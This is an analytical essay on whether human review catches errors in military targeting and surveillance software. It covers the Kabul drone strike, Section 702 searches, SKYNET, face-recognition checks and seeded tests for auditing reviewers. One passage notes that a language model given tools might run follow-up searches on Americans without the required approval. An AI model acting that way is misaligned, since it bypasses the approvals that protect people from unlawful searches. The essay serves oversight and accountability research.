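The drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021 is a useful comparison because Maven played no part in it and the reviewers had much more time. American forces believed a man driving a white Toyota was preparing an attack for the Islamic State, but he was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organization. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

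The Americans followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours, with several drones overhead. They watched live video and could have called off the strike. They still mistook his ordinary errands for preparations for an attack, and thought the water containers he loaded held explosives. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, though only to someone looking for one. Because Said is a named official and published his main conclusions within ten weeks, his review is better evidence than anything available on Minab.

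The Kabul strike suggests that mistakes of this kind did not begin with AI and that more time would not prevent them. A reviewer who spends eight hours collecting support for a wrong belief may end up more confident than one who spends 20 seconds on it. The staff needed someone assigned to argue that Ahmadi was a civilian, or someone who could watch the video without having heard the original tip.

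But the Kabul strike doesn't show that human analysts are as error-prone as a system like Maven, because it is a single case that became famous for going wrong. A fair comparison would need the share of wrong strikes with and without the software in similar conditions, and nobody has published those figures. Errors could also spread further with the software. The mistake in Kabul affected one car, while a wrong database entry or a badly chosen threshold can affect every target a system processes until someone corrects it.

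As in other cases, journalists helped bring the errors in Kabul to light. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it "righteous". It admitted the mistake 19 days later, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements and spoken to his family and colleagues. According to Airwars, the *New York Times* later obtained 66 partly redacted pages of the military's investigation through a freedom-of-information request. There were cameras, witnesses and foreign reporters in Kabul, which is rarely the case after a strike in rural Somalia.

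### Strikes that review stopped

No well-documented public case from Gaza, Somalia or Iran shows a reviewer rejecting a machine's flag and so preventing a strike on the wrong target. The 2019 note about Minab comes closest, because a human caught the error, but the finding never reached anyone who could act on it.

This is weaker evidence against review than it sounds, because reporters can learn about a wrong strike from bodies, fragments and relatives, while a rejected flag is recorded in a classified log, and often nobody ever learns whether the rejection was right. The officers in Gaza must have rejected some names, and analysts in the corps that tested Maven rejected labels every day. Some of those decisions probably saved lives. The Israeli air force has released footage of strikes it called off after children came into view, but it chose which footage to release, and the clips don't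 show how it found the targets.

The best-known case of a person overruling a machine's warning comes from the Cold War. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. Petrov did not control any weapons, and other people might have stopped retaliation even if he had passed the warning on.

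Petrov had less time than most of the reviewers in this section, but he had his own reasons to doubt the machine. An American first strike would probably have involved hundreds of missiles rather than five, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He could also report that the machine was wrong, and he did, although he later said he had been far from certain.

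## Reviewing flags in surveillance

Unlike a strike, surveillance usually has no single moment when someone can still prevent the harm, because the harm comes from many small decisions that different officials may make months apart.

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to know who supplies the army depot that the truck keeps visiting, so it starts collecting the driver's calls and messages. He has a cousin in Ohio, an American citizen, and her messages to him go into the database with his. A year later, an FBI agent on another case searches the database for her name and reads what she wrote. Another official puts her on a list of people to question at airports. If someone then asks a reviewer whether she is in touch with the driver, the reviewer will correctly say yes, but the government will already have collected and searched her messages and put her on the list.

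Rejecting a flag also achieves less than it does in targeting. After a reviewer rejects a flag on the cousin, her messages normally stay in the database, where the next search can find them. The review can also do harm, because an analyst may have to read much more of her correspondence to confirm she is harmless. Mistakes are easier to overlook too, since the cousin may never find out why officers keep stopping her, whereas a wrongful strike leaves wreckage and bereaved relatives.

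### When collection begins

For decades, the Pentagon's rules defined collection partly by a person's involvement. The Department of Defense's *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982) set out how military intelligence agencies could handle information about Americans. According to the text quoted in Heilman (2014), information counted as "collected" only when an employee had received it for use in official duties, and electronic data only once it had been "processed into intelligible form".

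Heilman concludes that, under the 1982 definition of collection, the National Security Agency (NSA) could process and index an email without collecting it, as long as no analyst read it in a report. The definition's wording is less clear than Heilman's conclusion, since an email that a computer can search is arguably already in intelligible form. But it at least allowed an agency to store large amounts of data and say it had collected very little. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Three months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency was gathering the phone records of millions of Americans. Clapper later compared collection to taking a book off a library shelf and reading it. Heilman thinks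 he was probably relying on the 1982 definition.

The Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2016) replaced the relevant parts of the 1982 rules. Information now counts as collected when an agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it. This does not cover data that passes only momentarily through a computer system, or web pages that an employee views without saving or using them. The cousin's messages would therefore count as collected on arrival, even if nobody opened them.

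The change makes the limits on collection apply earlier, but doesn't require anyone to look at the messages soon. The 2016 manual lets agencies hold some information from abroad for up to 25 years while they decide whether to retain it. Intercepted messages fall under separate rules, usually with a five-year limit. The Pentagon issued new rules for signals intelligence in 2021 and reissued its broader directive on intelligence activities in 2024. No later public version seems to have restored the old definition.

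### Four stages of bulk interception

The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case that campaign groups and journalists brought after Snowden's leaks. It concerned bulk interception, in which an agency copies the traffic on a cable and then looks for what it wants. The court divided the process into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications, along with data about who sent them and when, and stores them for a time.
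2. Software applies selectors, such as an email address, to pick out some of them.
3. Analysts examine what the software has picked out.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them and may share them with others.

The court held that the right to privacy applies at every stage. The interference is fairly slight if the agency intercepts a message and immediately discards it, but it grows as the process continues, so safeguards are most needed when an analyst examines a particular person's messages. But a promise that a human reviews every flag covers only that examination, the third stage, after the chosen selectors have determined which messages the analyst will see.

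The judges accepted bulk interception in principle but required "end-to-end safeguards". The British system then in force fell short in three ways. A government minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and staff did not need prior internal approval to use a selector linked to an identifiable person. Britain has since added approval by a judicial commissioner. The ruling doesn't bind the United States, but its four stages are a useful checklist for any system because one can ask who could have refused at each stage.

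### Who approves a search under Section 702

The main American program, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, instead lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of chosen foreigners abroad. A special court approves the rules and categories once a year, but not the individual targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Agencies would get the cousin's messages to the driver through what officials call incidental collection.

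Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026. Collection continues because the court had already approved it in March for another year, until March 17, 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the Director of National Intelligence told Congress in November that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in collection.

An FBI employee who wants to search the database for the cousin must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI attorney, a procedure Congress wrote into law in 2024. The Justice Department reviews the searches afterwards. No judge is involved, but there is a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the search may not go ahead until someone approves it. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, which officials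 described as a slight increase.

Before the procedure, single decisions had covered thousands of people. A surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper searches in an April 2022 opinion, according to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous newsletter by Locke Step. One batch covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence. The government's privacy board identified such batch searches as one of the program's greatest risks in a 2023 report, quoted in *Congress Still Has a Chance To Curb Section 702 Surveillance Abuses* (Tuccille, 2026).

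Analysts have since been able to use software to get around the approval step. An analyst could bring up everything involving the driver, who is a foreigner, then filter the results to the cousin and read her messages without typing her name into a search. In a still-secret ruling of March 17, 2026, the court reportedly found that narrowing results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that analysts had used such filters without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. The government missed a September 13 legal deadline to publish the ruling or a summary.

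Auditors can't check searches that analysts don't log, and the yearly count leaves them out, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out. This weakens the FBI's best evidence that review works. The government claims that 98.9 percent of the bureau's searches for Americans follow the rules, and an inspector general arrived at a similar 98.6 percent. At the first rate, only about 80 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would have broken the rules. But both rates presumably cover only logged searches, and outsiders don't know how many filtered searches went unlogged.

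Internal oversight had some success. The Justice Department told the court in February 2025 that one such tool, the FBI's "participants filter", had run searches that nobody had properly counted. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre despre modul în care sunt supravegheați* reports that the FBI switched the tool off the next month and later restored it with changes. The later ruling apparently concerns similar tools more broadly.

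Civil liberties groups want officials to get a judge's approval before searching collected messages for Americans. The government replies that it needs no second permission to search messages it collected lawfully. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that such a search is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. A trial judge later ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for one US resident had violated the amendment. In April 2026 the House passed a bill that would require monthly outside review of every FBI search for an American and approval by attorneys instead of supervisors, but the Senate voted not to take it up. These proposals would do little for the driver, because a warrant rule for Americans' messages does not protect foreigners.

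### SKYNET and the couriers

The best public example of software flagging people rather than messages is SKYNET, a program for finding al-Qaeda couriers from phone records in Pakistan. In 2015, *The Intercept* published NSA slides describing the program. The software flagged people whose travel, calling habits and changes of phone resembled those of known couriers, without analyzing the content of their calls.

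The best result on the slides was a false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent, at a setting that missed half the couriers. Applied to about 55 million people, that rate would wrongly flag about 4,400. An earlier version, with a rate of 0.18 percent, would have wrongly flagged 99,000. The number of real couriers is unknown, but if there were 100, the software would find 50 of them, and about 1 percent of the people it flagged would be couriers. With 1,000 couriers, that share would be about 10 percent.

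The rates themselves may be unreliable. Grothoff and Porup (2016) explain in Ars Technica's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* that the developers had only seven known couriers. The developers trained the software on six and tested whether it could find the seventh. They used a random sample of 100,000 people for comparison, so a rate of 0.008 percent represents eight people.

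One of the highest-scoring people was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda visits many of the same places as its couriers and talks to some of the same people. Whoever prepared the slide noted that he worked for Al Jazeera but also described him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. They therefore had an innocent explanation for his score but do not seem to have been persuaded by it.

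It isn't known whether the NSA used SKYNET beyond these tests, who reviewed its flags, or whether a flag ever led to a strike. The Ars Technica headline goes well beyond the evidence. By the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count, the whole American drone campaign in Pakistan killed about 2,500 to 4,000 people, so it can't have killed all 4,400 people the software would have wrongly flagged. Zaidan sued the US government, but a judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because a high SKYNET score did not show that he was on a list of people to kill.

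Two or three analysts could have reviewed the 4,400 false alarms in about a year, spending an hour on each. But phone records alone would rarely have cleared anyone, since those records had produced the flags. The analysts would probably have needed to listen to calls and look into each person's friends and relatives, so careful review would have put 4,400 innocent people under closer surveillance.

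### People checking face matches

Evidence on how people check face recognition flags is better, because researchers and journalists can observe civilian agencies. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. The software searched a large database and returned the faces most similar to the applicant's. A person then decided whether any of them showed the applicant.

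Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, so practice alone doesn't seem to help. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did 20 percentage points better. The task is hard partly because the software works well enough to fill the list with lookalikes.

For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed officers reviewing matches in the street. Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and the software produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyze. Officers rejected 16 and decided to act on 26. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. Review removed some flags, though nobody knows how many of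 the 16 rejections were right, and most of the stops were still mistakes. The police objected to the report's tone and preferred to measure errors as a share of all the faces scanned, which gives a much lower error rate.

The precision of London's alerts has gone from poor to very high. The Metropolitan Police's report on the year to September 2025 gives ten false alerts out of roughly 2,000, from more than 3 million faces. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. These are the force's own figures, but the improvement is large even allowing for that. Better software and a suitable threshold probably account for most of it. With so few wrong alerts, it is hard to judge from these figures how well officers catch them.

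A separate British system, which searches police photographs after a crime, shows how a promise of human review can make a lower threshold easier to defend. Government-commissioned tests published in December 2025 found that at one setting it wrongly returned matches for 0.04 percent of white subjects but 5.5 percent of Black subjects. According to *The Guardian*, police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the disparity, then reversed the decision after the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Officials noted that trained staff check every match, but White and colleagues' results give reason to ask how accurate those checks are.

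In the United States, a *Washington Post* investigation in January 2025 found that 15 police departments had arrested people identified by face recognition without other evidence connecting them to the crime. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests. Basic checks, such as confirming an alibi, could have prevented most of them. In New York that April, police arrested Trevis Williams after software matched him to a grainy video and a witness picked his photograph. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. The witness's mistaken identification was not an independent second review, because the photographs she chose from included a lookalike found by the software.

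Soldiers comparing faces at a checkpoint perform much the same perceptual task, and there is little reason to think they do it better. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Israeli forces had used face recognition in Gaza and that it sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. Soldiers detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha after the system flagged him, and released him two days later. The error rates don't carry over to military use, because cameras, watchlists and lighting differ, and they don't apply to recognizing trucks from above. Armies also often lack the means that civilian police have to discover mistakes. A London officer can ask for identification within minutes, and Williams had a lawyer who could show that his phone had been miles away.

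### Data that agencies can buy

An agency may be able to follow the cousin without intercepting anything, because phone apps send location data to advertisers, brokers resell it, and the government can buy it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it buys.

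Under the Pentagon's 2016 manual, information counts as publicly available if the public can buy it, which supports the purchases. The Department of Defense's *DOD Guidelines Fact Sheet* (2016) calls obtaining public information "one of the least intrusive collection methods". That description fits reading a newspaper better than buying data that shows where someone sleeps, worships and sees a doctor.

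The Defense Intelligence Agency required human approval to search American location data, which it kept in a separate database. It said it had approved such searches only five times in two and a half years. But the agency had chosen this policy itself, and it already held the data of the people it never searched for. In 2024, the House passed a bill that would have required a court order for many purchases of such data, but it never became law. Civil liberties groups are asking Congress for a similar rule in the current debate over Section 702.

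### When software can read everything

Until recently, an agency could store far more messages than it could read. Suppose a million people each send and receive 2,000 words a day. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute needs eight minutes per person, so reading everything would take nearly 17,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A large language model could process the same text for around $1,300 a day, if it costs 50 cents to process a million tokens (the word fragments that such models process). With a language model reading the messages, the shortage of analysts no longer limits how many people an agency can examine, only how many flags it can review.

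A low error rate is less reassuring when software examines the same people every day. If a model monitored a million people and wrongly flagged one in a thousand at random each day, reviewers would get 1,000 false alarms daily, and about 31 percent of those people would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. Real errors wouldn't be random and would probably fall more heavily on people who write in dialect, joke about violence or have relatives in a town considered suspicious.

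A language model can also change what the reviewer reads, because it can return a summary where a keyword search returns the messages themselves. If the cousin writes "the flour comes on Thursday", the model may describe this as a possible coded reference to a delivery. The reviewer can catch the mistake by opening the conversation, but a reviewer with hundreds of summaries may not open it, and will then miss any innocent explanation the summary leaves out.

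Existing controls are designed for a human analyst searching for a particular person. An analyst could instead ask a model which of the driver's contacts sound sympathetic to the enemy, without naming any of them. Under the reasoning reported from the secret March ruling, an answer singling out the cousin should probably count as a search for her, but no published decision settles this. The model might also run further searches on its own. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in Anthropic's case that Claude, when given tools, can carry out tasks without continuing direction from the user. If each follow-up search for an American needs a supervisor's approval, the software would have to stop and wait for that approval.

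There is little public evidence of such use, but at least one army has tried to build the tool. *The Guardian*, *+972* and *Local Call* reported in March 2025 that Israeli military intelligence had been training a language model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations so that officers could ask it questions about people. The three outlets could not establish whether the model was in use.

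### The case for machine filtering

Officials have long argued that software protects privacy because it keeps people from reading innocent messages. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, made this argument in the *Washington Post* in 2005, writing that a computer is not a sentient being and that its initial sifting keeps officers from reading most private data. In 2013, the NSA said that it "touches" 1.6 percent of internet traffic and selects 0.025 percent of that for review, so that analysts look at only 0.00004 percent of the total. The correct product is 0.0004 percent, ten times as much. That is still a tiny share, but it comes to about seven terabytes a day, based on the total traffic figure that the agency took from a technology company.

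The argument has some merit. If agencies must look for a few dangerous messages among millions, most people would rather have software discard their messages than have an officer read them. A language model could strengthen the case by correctly classifying the message about flour as harmless, where a keyword filter would have sent it to an analyst. The searches are also valuable. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January 2026 that the government credits Section 702 with helping to disrupt terrorist attacks, kidnappings and intrusions into American networks, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026).

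The argument works best when embarrassment is the main harm, since a computer doesn't gossip, and less well when the output has consequences. If a model's score is enough to get the cousin stopped at the airport, it helps her little that no officer read her messages, and she might even have been better off if one had. The people whose messages officers do read also include everyone the software wrongly suspects.

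Filtering protects the people whose messages the software doesn't flag if the agency deletes those messages at once. The European court treated immediate discarding as a fairly minor interference. But an agency that stores the messages for five years can search them again with a new model or a new question at any time in that period.

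## Setting up and auditing review that can catch errors

A unit that wants its reviewers to catch errors has to make most of the arrangements before the first flag arrives. No armed force seems to have published a procedure with all the steps below. Each step responds to a weakness that experiments or wartime failures have exposed, and each takes time, requires staff or leads to missed targets.

### The procedure

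The unit first writes down what a reviewer must establish before approving a flag. The screen should show whether the analyst is confirming only that the vehicle is a truck or also that the enemy is using it. American commands don't yet share a standard for this. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the Joint Staff had not standardized how much confidence in the intelligence a commander needs before treating a target as positively identified (DoD OIG, 2026). The Joint Staff replied that its instructions only required it to standardize the terminology. A stricter question will produce more "can't tell" answers, so the unit needs someone to handle them.

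Next, the reviewer looks at the frame without the box and label, records a judgment, and only then sees what the software concluded. Reviewers with poor evidence may still defer to the software, as the experiments with the robot showed, but the unit will have a record of how often they change their minds and in which direction. If this takes ten extra seconds per flag, checking all 1,178 flags in the highway example would take more than three hours of an eight-hour shift, while checking a random tenth would take about 20 minutes. Reviewers can still guess that the software detected something because the frame is in the queue. Mixing in some unflagged frames solves that problem and helps with a later step.

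Before approving a nomination, the reviewer also needs a source that the machine did not use, such as a recent report from the ground. Finding one gets harder as the software takes in more data, since a system that combines 150 inputs may already have used the source the reviewer finds. Sources that look separate can also have the same origin, as probably happened in the reviews of the Minab school. Checking another source takes sensor time, and the targeted truck may drive off in the meantime. When no independent source exists, the reviewer should record that the approval depends on the machine alone, so that the commander knows.

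The unit then sets a minimum time per flag and a maximum number of flags per reviewer, because a minimum time alone only creates a backlog. At two minutes a flag, a reviewer who works six and a half hours of an eight-hour shift can handle 195 flags, so the highway would need seven reviewers instead of one. The unit also has to decide what happens to the 196th flag. It can hold the flag, give it to someone else, or raise the threshold so that the flag never appears. If nobody has decided, the reviewer will probably speed up. A minimum time doesn't guarantee attention, since a bored analyst can wait for the timer to run out.

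Reviewers must be able to refuse without penalty. A refusal must stop the nomination until a more senior officer overrides it in writing. The reviewer must not have to prove that the driver is a civilian, and nobody's performance report may count approvals. Some lawful targets will escape as a result. To protect themselves, reviewers may also refuse too often, which a test can detect.

For every flag, the unit logs the frame the reviewer saw, the label and score, the software version and threshold, the other sources opened, the first judgment, the final decision, the reason and the time taken. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a general book on managing data, call a record like this "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data to the effect. Without one, an army may be unable to say whether software played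 any part in a strike. According to Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the Pentagon said it could not tell whether it had used software in this way in its 2024 strikes in Iraq. The unit also has to store and protect the logs, and reviewers who expect an investigator to read their doubts may write down fewer of them.

Someone also has to check a sample of what the software did not flag. A random sample gives a weak guarantee when real targets are rare. If a reviewer checks 1,000 of the 98,822 unflagged vehicles on the highway and finds nothing military, the share of misses is probably below 0.3 percent, but that could still mean almost 300 missed vehicles. At 24 seconds per vehicle, the check takes most of a shift. Even if the unit concentrates on vehicles that scored just below the threshold, it should include some random ones to catch targets that the software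 scored far below it.

Finally, the unit traces outcomes back to decisions. If a struck truck is found to have carried flour, investigators should be able to find the flag, the threshold, the reviewer's reason and every other approval that relied on the same database entry. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus goes further and proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend the system in comparable missions until an independent review has examined the data and approvals. Tracing is the most expensive step because it needs people who can find out what happened on the ground.

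### A seeded test

In a seeded test, an auditor places known errors among the real flags and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports run similar tests with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. For the truck detector, the auditor could use old frames of buses and farm trucks that the detector wrongly labeled as military, if the unit kept them. Reviewers can be told that tests happen, but not which items are tests. The program has to remove each seeded item after the reviewer has judged it, so that no fake target reaches a targeting officer.

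Known-answer tests matter partly because people can be badly wrong about how well a system performs. AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told PBS that the Air Force once believed a targeting model was 90 percent accurate when it was only 25 percent accurate in practice.

Suppose the auditor seeds 12 errors in each of five shifts, which adds about five minutes of work to a shift. The reviewers catch 54 of the 60, or 90 percent. Because 60 is a small sample, the true catch rate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 80 to 95 percent (by Wilson's method). On the highway, with 998 false alarms in a shift, reviewers would wrongly approve about 200 at the low end of that range and about 50 at the high end.

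The average may also combine different catch rates for easy and hard errors. If 30 of the seeds were obvious buses and the reviewers caught them all, they caught only 24 of the 30 farm trucks, or 80 percent, with an interval from about 63 to 90 percent. If most of the detector's real mistakes are farm trucks, 80 percent is the better estimate. A supplier or commander could raise the score by seeding more buses, so someone outside the unit should choose the items.

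The auditor should also seed flags known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors and get a perfect score. If reviewers approve 57 of 60 correct flags, they are rejecting about 5 percent of the real military vehicles. A commander can weigh that rate against the errors caught.

Showing that reviewers almost never miss an error takes a much larger test. If they missed 1 percent of errors, they would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of catching 300 in a row. An auditor who seeds 300 errors and sees none missed can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent. At 12 seeded errors a shift, this would take 25 shifts. If reviewers missed one, the auditor would need a test of about 475 errors to make the same claim. The seeded errors also have to vary, because 300 pictures of the same three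 tractors mostly test whether reviewers recognize those tractors.

These results describe the unit as a whole, under the conditions at the time of the test. If ten reviewers split the 60 seeds evenly, each saw only six, so one who missed two may just have been unlucky. A unit that moves from desert to jungle, or installs a new version of the detector, has to test again.

### Reading a low rejection rate

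Suppose a unit's reviewers reject 20 of every 1,000 flags. If the detector made 20 mistakes and the reviewers found them all, they caught every error. If it made 300 mistakes and they found 20, they caught 7 percent. The rejection rate is 2 percent in both cases, so by itself it doesn't measure how well the reviewers catch errors. A test with 60 seeded errors would distinguish the two cases, because the reviewers in the first would catch nearly all of them and those in the second about four.

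The review log can show signs of failing review without any test. One sign is that approval times don't vary with difficulty. A reviewer who spends eight seconds on a sharp picture of a truck and eight on a gray smear under trees is probably not examining either. Another sign is a rejection rate that falls as volume rises. If reviewers reject 30 of 300 flags on a quiet day, they should reject about 120 of 1,200 on a busy one. If they reject only 36, they have either lowered their standards or received much better flags.

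Auditors should also compare the reviewers' written reasons with the software's output. A reason such as "vehicle consistent with military truck" is no evidence that the reviewer made an independent judgment if the same words appeared on the screen, especially if they recur in 400 of 500 entries. Such copying may become more common with language models, which can write a fluent reason for the reviewer to paste.

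Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Experienced analysts may recognize most vehicles at a glance, and a drop-down menu forces everybody to use the same words. The signs are most useful for deciding where to look first and which reviewers or kinds of flag to test.

### What others have proposed

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has focused on the organization around the reviewer. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners, and American air defenses. They recommended standards for what users must understand, consistent interface design, and regular review of an organization's own policies. An army could adopt all of this without slowing down much, so it is the proposal commanders would most readily accept.

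The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for more, arguing in a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict that decisions may have to happen at "human speed" rather than "machine speed". In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limits on where, for how long and against what other autonomous weapons may operate. The 2021 proposals don't directly cover a detector that flags trucks for an analyst. The argument about speed does, but it is also the one armed forces are least likely to accept.

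The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body that can hold hearings but can't write laws, held a hearing on September 16, 2026. Its official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), explicitly included decision-support systems. Witnesses were more concerned with the conditions surrounding a human's approval than with the approval itself. According to Oliverio, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance warned against treating an approval button as control. The ethicist Joe Chapa stressed auditability and training, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International raised the difficulty of tracing what AI contributed to a strike.

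CSET's proposals would mostly help with the interface, reviewers' workload and their authority to refuse. The Red Cross's would mostly help with the minimum time for review, and the witnesses' with the log and the tracing of outcomes. Neither CSET nor the Red Cross specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch, so an army could adopt both their recommendations and still not know whether its review worked.

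A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the Pentagon waive a ban on some autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, their error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The Senate's annual defense bill includes the ban but not the waiver, and so presumably not the error-rate condition. Section 1647 of the defense bill goes further than the organizational changes in section 917. It covers AI used in targeting, sets up a repository of failures, and requires training in how to question, override or disengage the software. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain outputs to a person for extra review, and one from Senator Mark Kelly would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. Just Security points out that the bills do not specify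 how much time and information an operator needs, and give little detail on what the records must contain.

### The objection about speed

All of this takes time, which an enemy may exploit. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, describes the military idea behind this objection, that the side that observes and decides faster has the advantage. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency, where staff can watch one car for hours, would be much use in a war with China. The Pentagon insists in its plan for reducing civilian harm that the plan can be scaled up for such a war, but nobody has had to do so.

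The objection is strongest for defenses against missiles. Emil Michael told senators in May 2026 that a planned space-based interceptor might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He concluded that policy has to account for different levels of risk. Critics of the Pentagon could accept this, because it supports tiered review. Missile defense would go in the fastest tier. A military truck on an empty road might get a shortened check, and a building in a town might get the full procedure with a second reviewer. Section 1647 also sets two risk tiers that require different levels of human judgment.

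Officers who want quick approval will be tempted to put every target in the urgent tier, for example by describing a parked truck as a fleeting target. The log should therefore record who chose the tier and why, and auditors should sample the urgent tier more heavily. Defining the tiers by things an auditor can check, such as whether the target is moving and whether people live nearby, would also help.

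The other reply is to do more of the work before combat. War on the Rocks argues that allied governments should agree which judgments will stay human before they fully integrate the software. Commands should also check their targets in advance. Re-examining 10,000 fixed sites against new imagery, at two hours per site each year, would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time analysts. This would have given someone a chance to correct the entry for the Minab school, and it would take no time on the first day of a war. It would not have helped with the truck, which nobody knew about in advance. The opening pace of a war may also not last. Airwars counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, an average of 425 a day.

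War on the Rocks also suggests using AI as a "live red team" that continuously challenges the targeting software's recommendations. This could check thousands of nominations without slowing anyone down, if the red-team model has its own data. But the article acknowledges that questioning the software's reasoning can use up the time the software saved. An army would also have to run a separate seeded test on the red team.

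### Can the Pentagon count its errors?

Unlike a seeded test, tracing outcomes requires access to the battlefield. The best evidence on whether American forces can trace outcomes is the inspector general's May 2026 review of a 2022 plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm, though the review isn't about AI. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions due by September 2025. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives according to the body of the report, or six according to its appendix, but it finished none of the 11 by the deadline.

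The plan included a shared platform for recording civilian harm, which would have let investigators look for patterns across commands. The review describes the platform as on track for use in October 2025, but its appendix reports that users found it unusable in testing. The Army then stopped funding it. The Joint Staff had also never set minimum standards for assessing a report of civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult, so two commands could investigate similar strikes and reach different counts.

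Some of the work was promising. The Joint Special Operations Command wrote its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. The Army reopened a school for red teams, whose job includes preventing mistaken identification, but stopped funding its instructors.

Officials disputed parts of the review. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said the Pentagon's civilian protection center still had full-time staff and that he saw no need for a compliance plan. The Joint Staff said it had verified the commands' progress reports. DoD OIG answered that the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence for its objections, though the evaluators acknowledged that they could not see the tool that tracked progress.

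These problems predate the 2025 cuts. In 2021 the same office found that Central Command's records on civilian casualties were too incomplete to show whether its units had followed policy. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that the Pentagon set goals for measuring whether its plan was working, and the Pentagon disagreed.

On the day the review came out, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reported strikes that had harmed civilians, according to The Intercept (2026). In July, The Intercept (2026) cited a new report that the protection center had scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. An assistant could help a small staff assess more reports, but it could also wrongly dismiss some, and without good records nobody could tell how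 many.

American forces could measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch, but can't reliably count how many real errors they miss. An army in that position has more reason to run tests with planted errors, since these may give it the only error rate it can get.

### What an outsider can ask for

Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI output in the Iran campaign was subject to human review, at what point, and whether a human had verified the school as a target. These were reasonable questions, but the Pentagon could truthfully answer "yes" to the last one if someone had looked at the old database entry. It would be better to ask what the reviewer looked at that the software had not used.

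Someone without clearance can't ask for the footage or the list of objects the detector confuses, but can ask for numbers and rules that reveal neither:

- How many seeded errors did reviewers see in the past year, how many did they catch, and who chose them?
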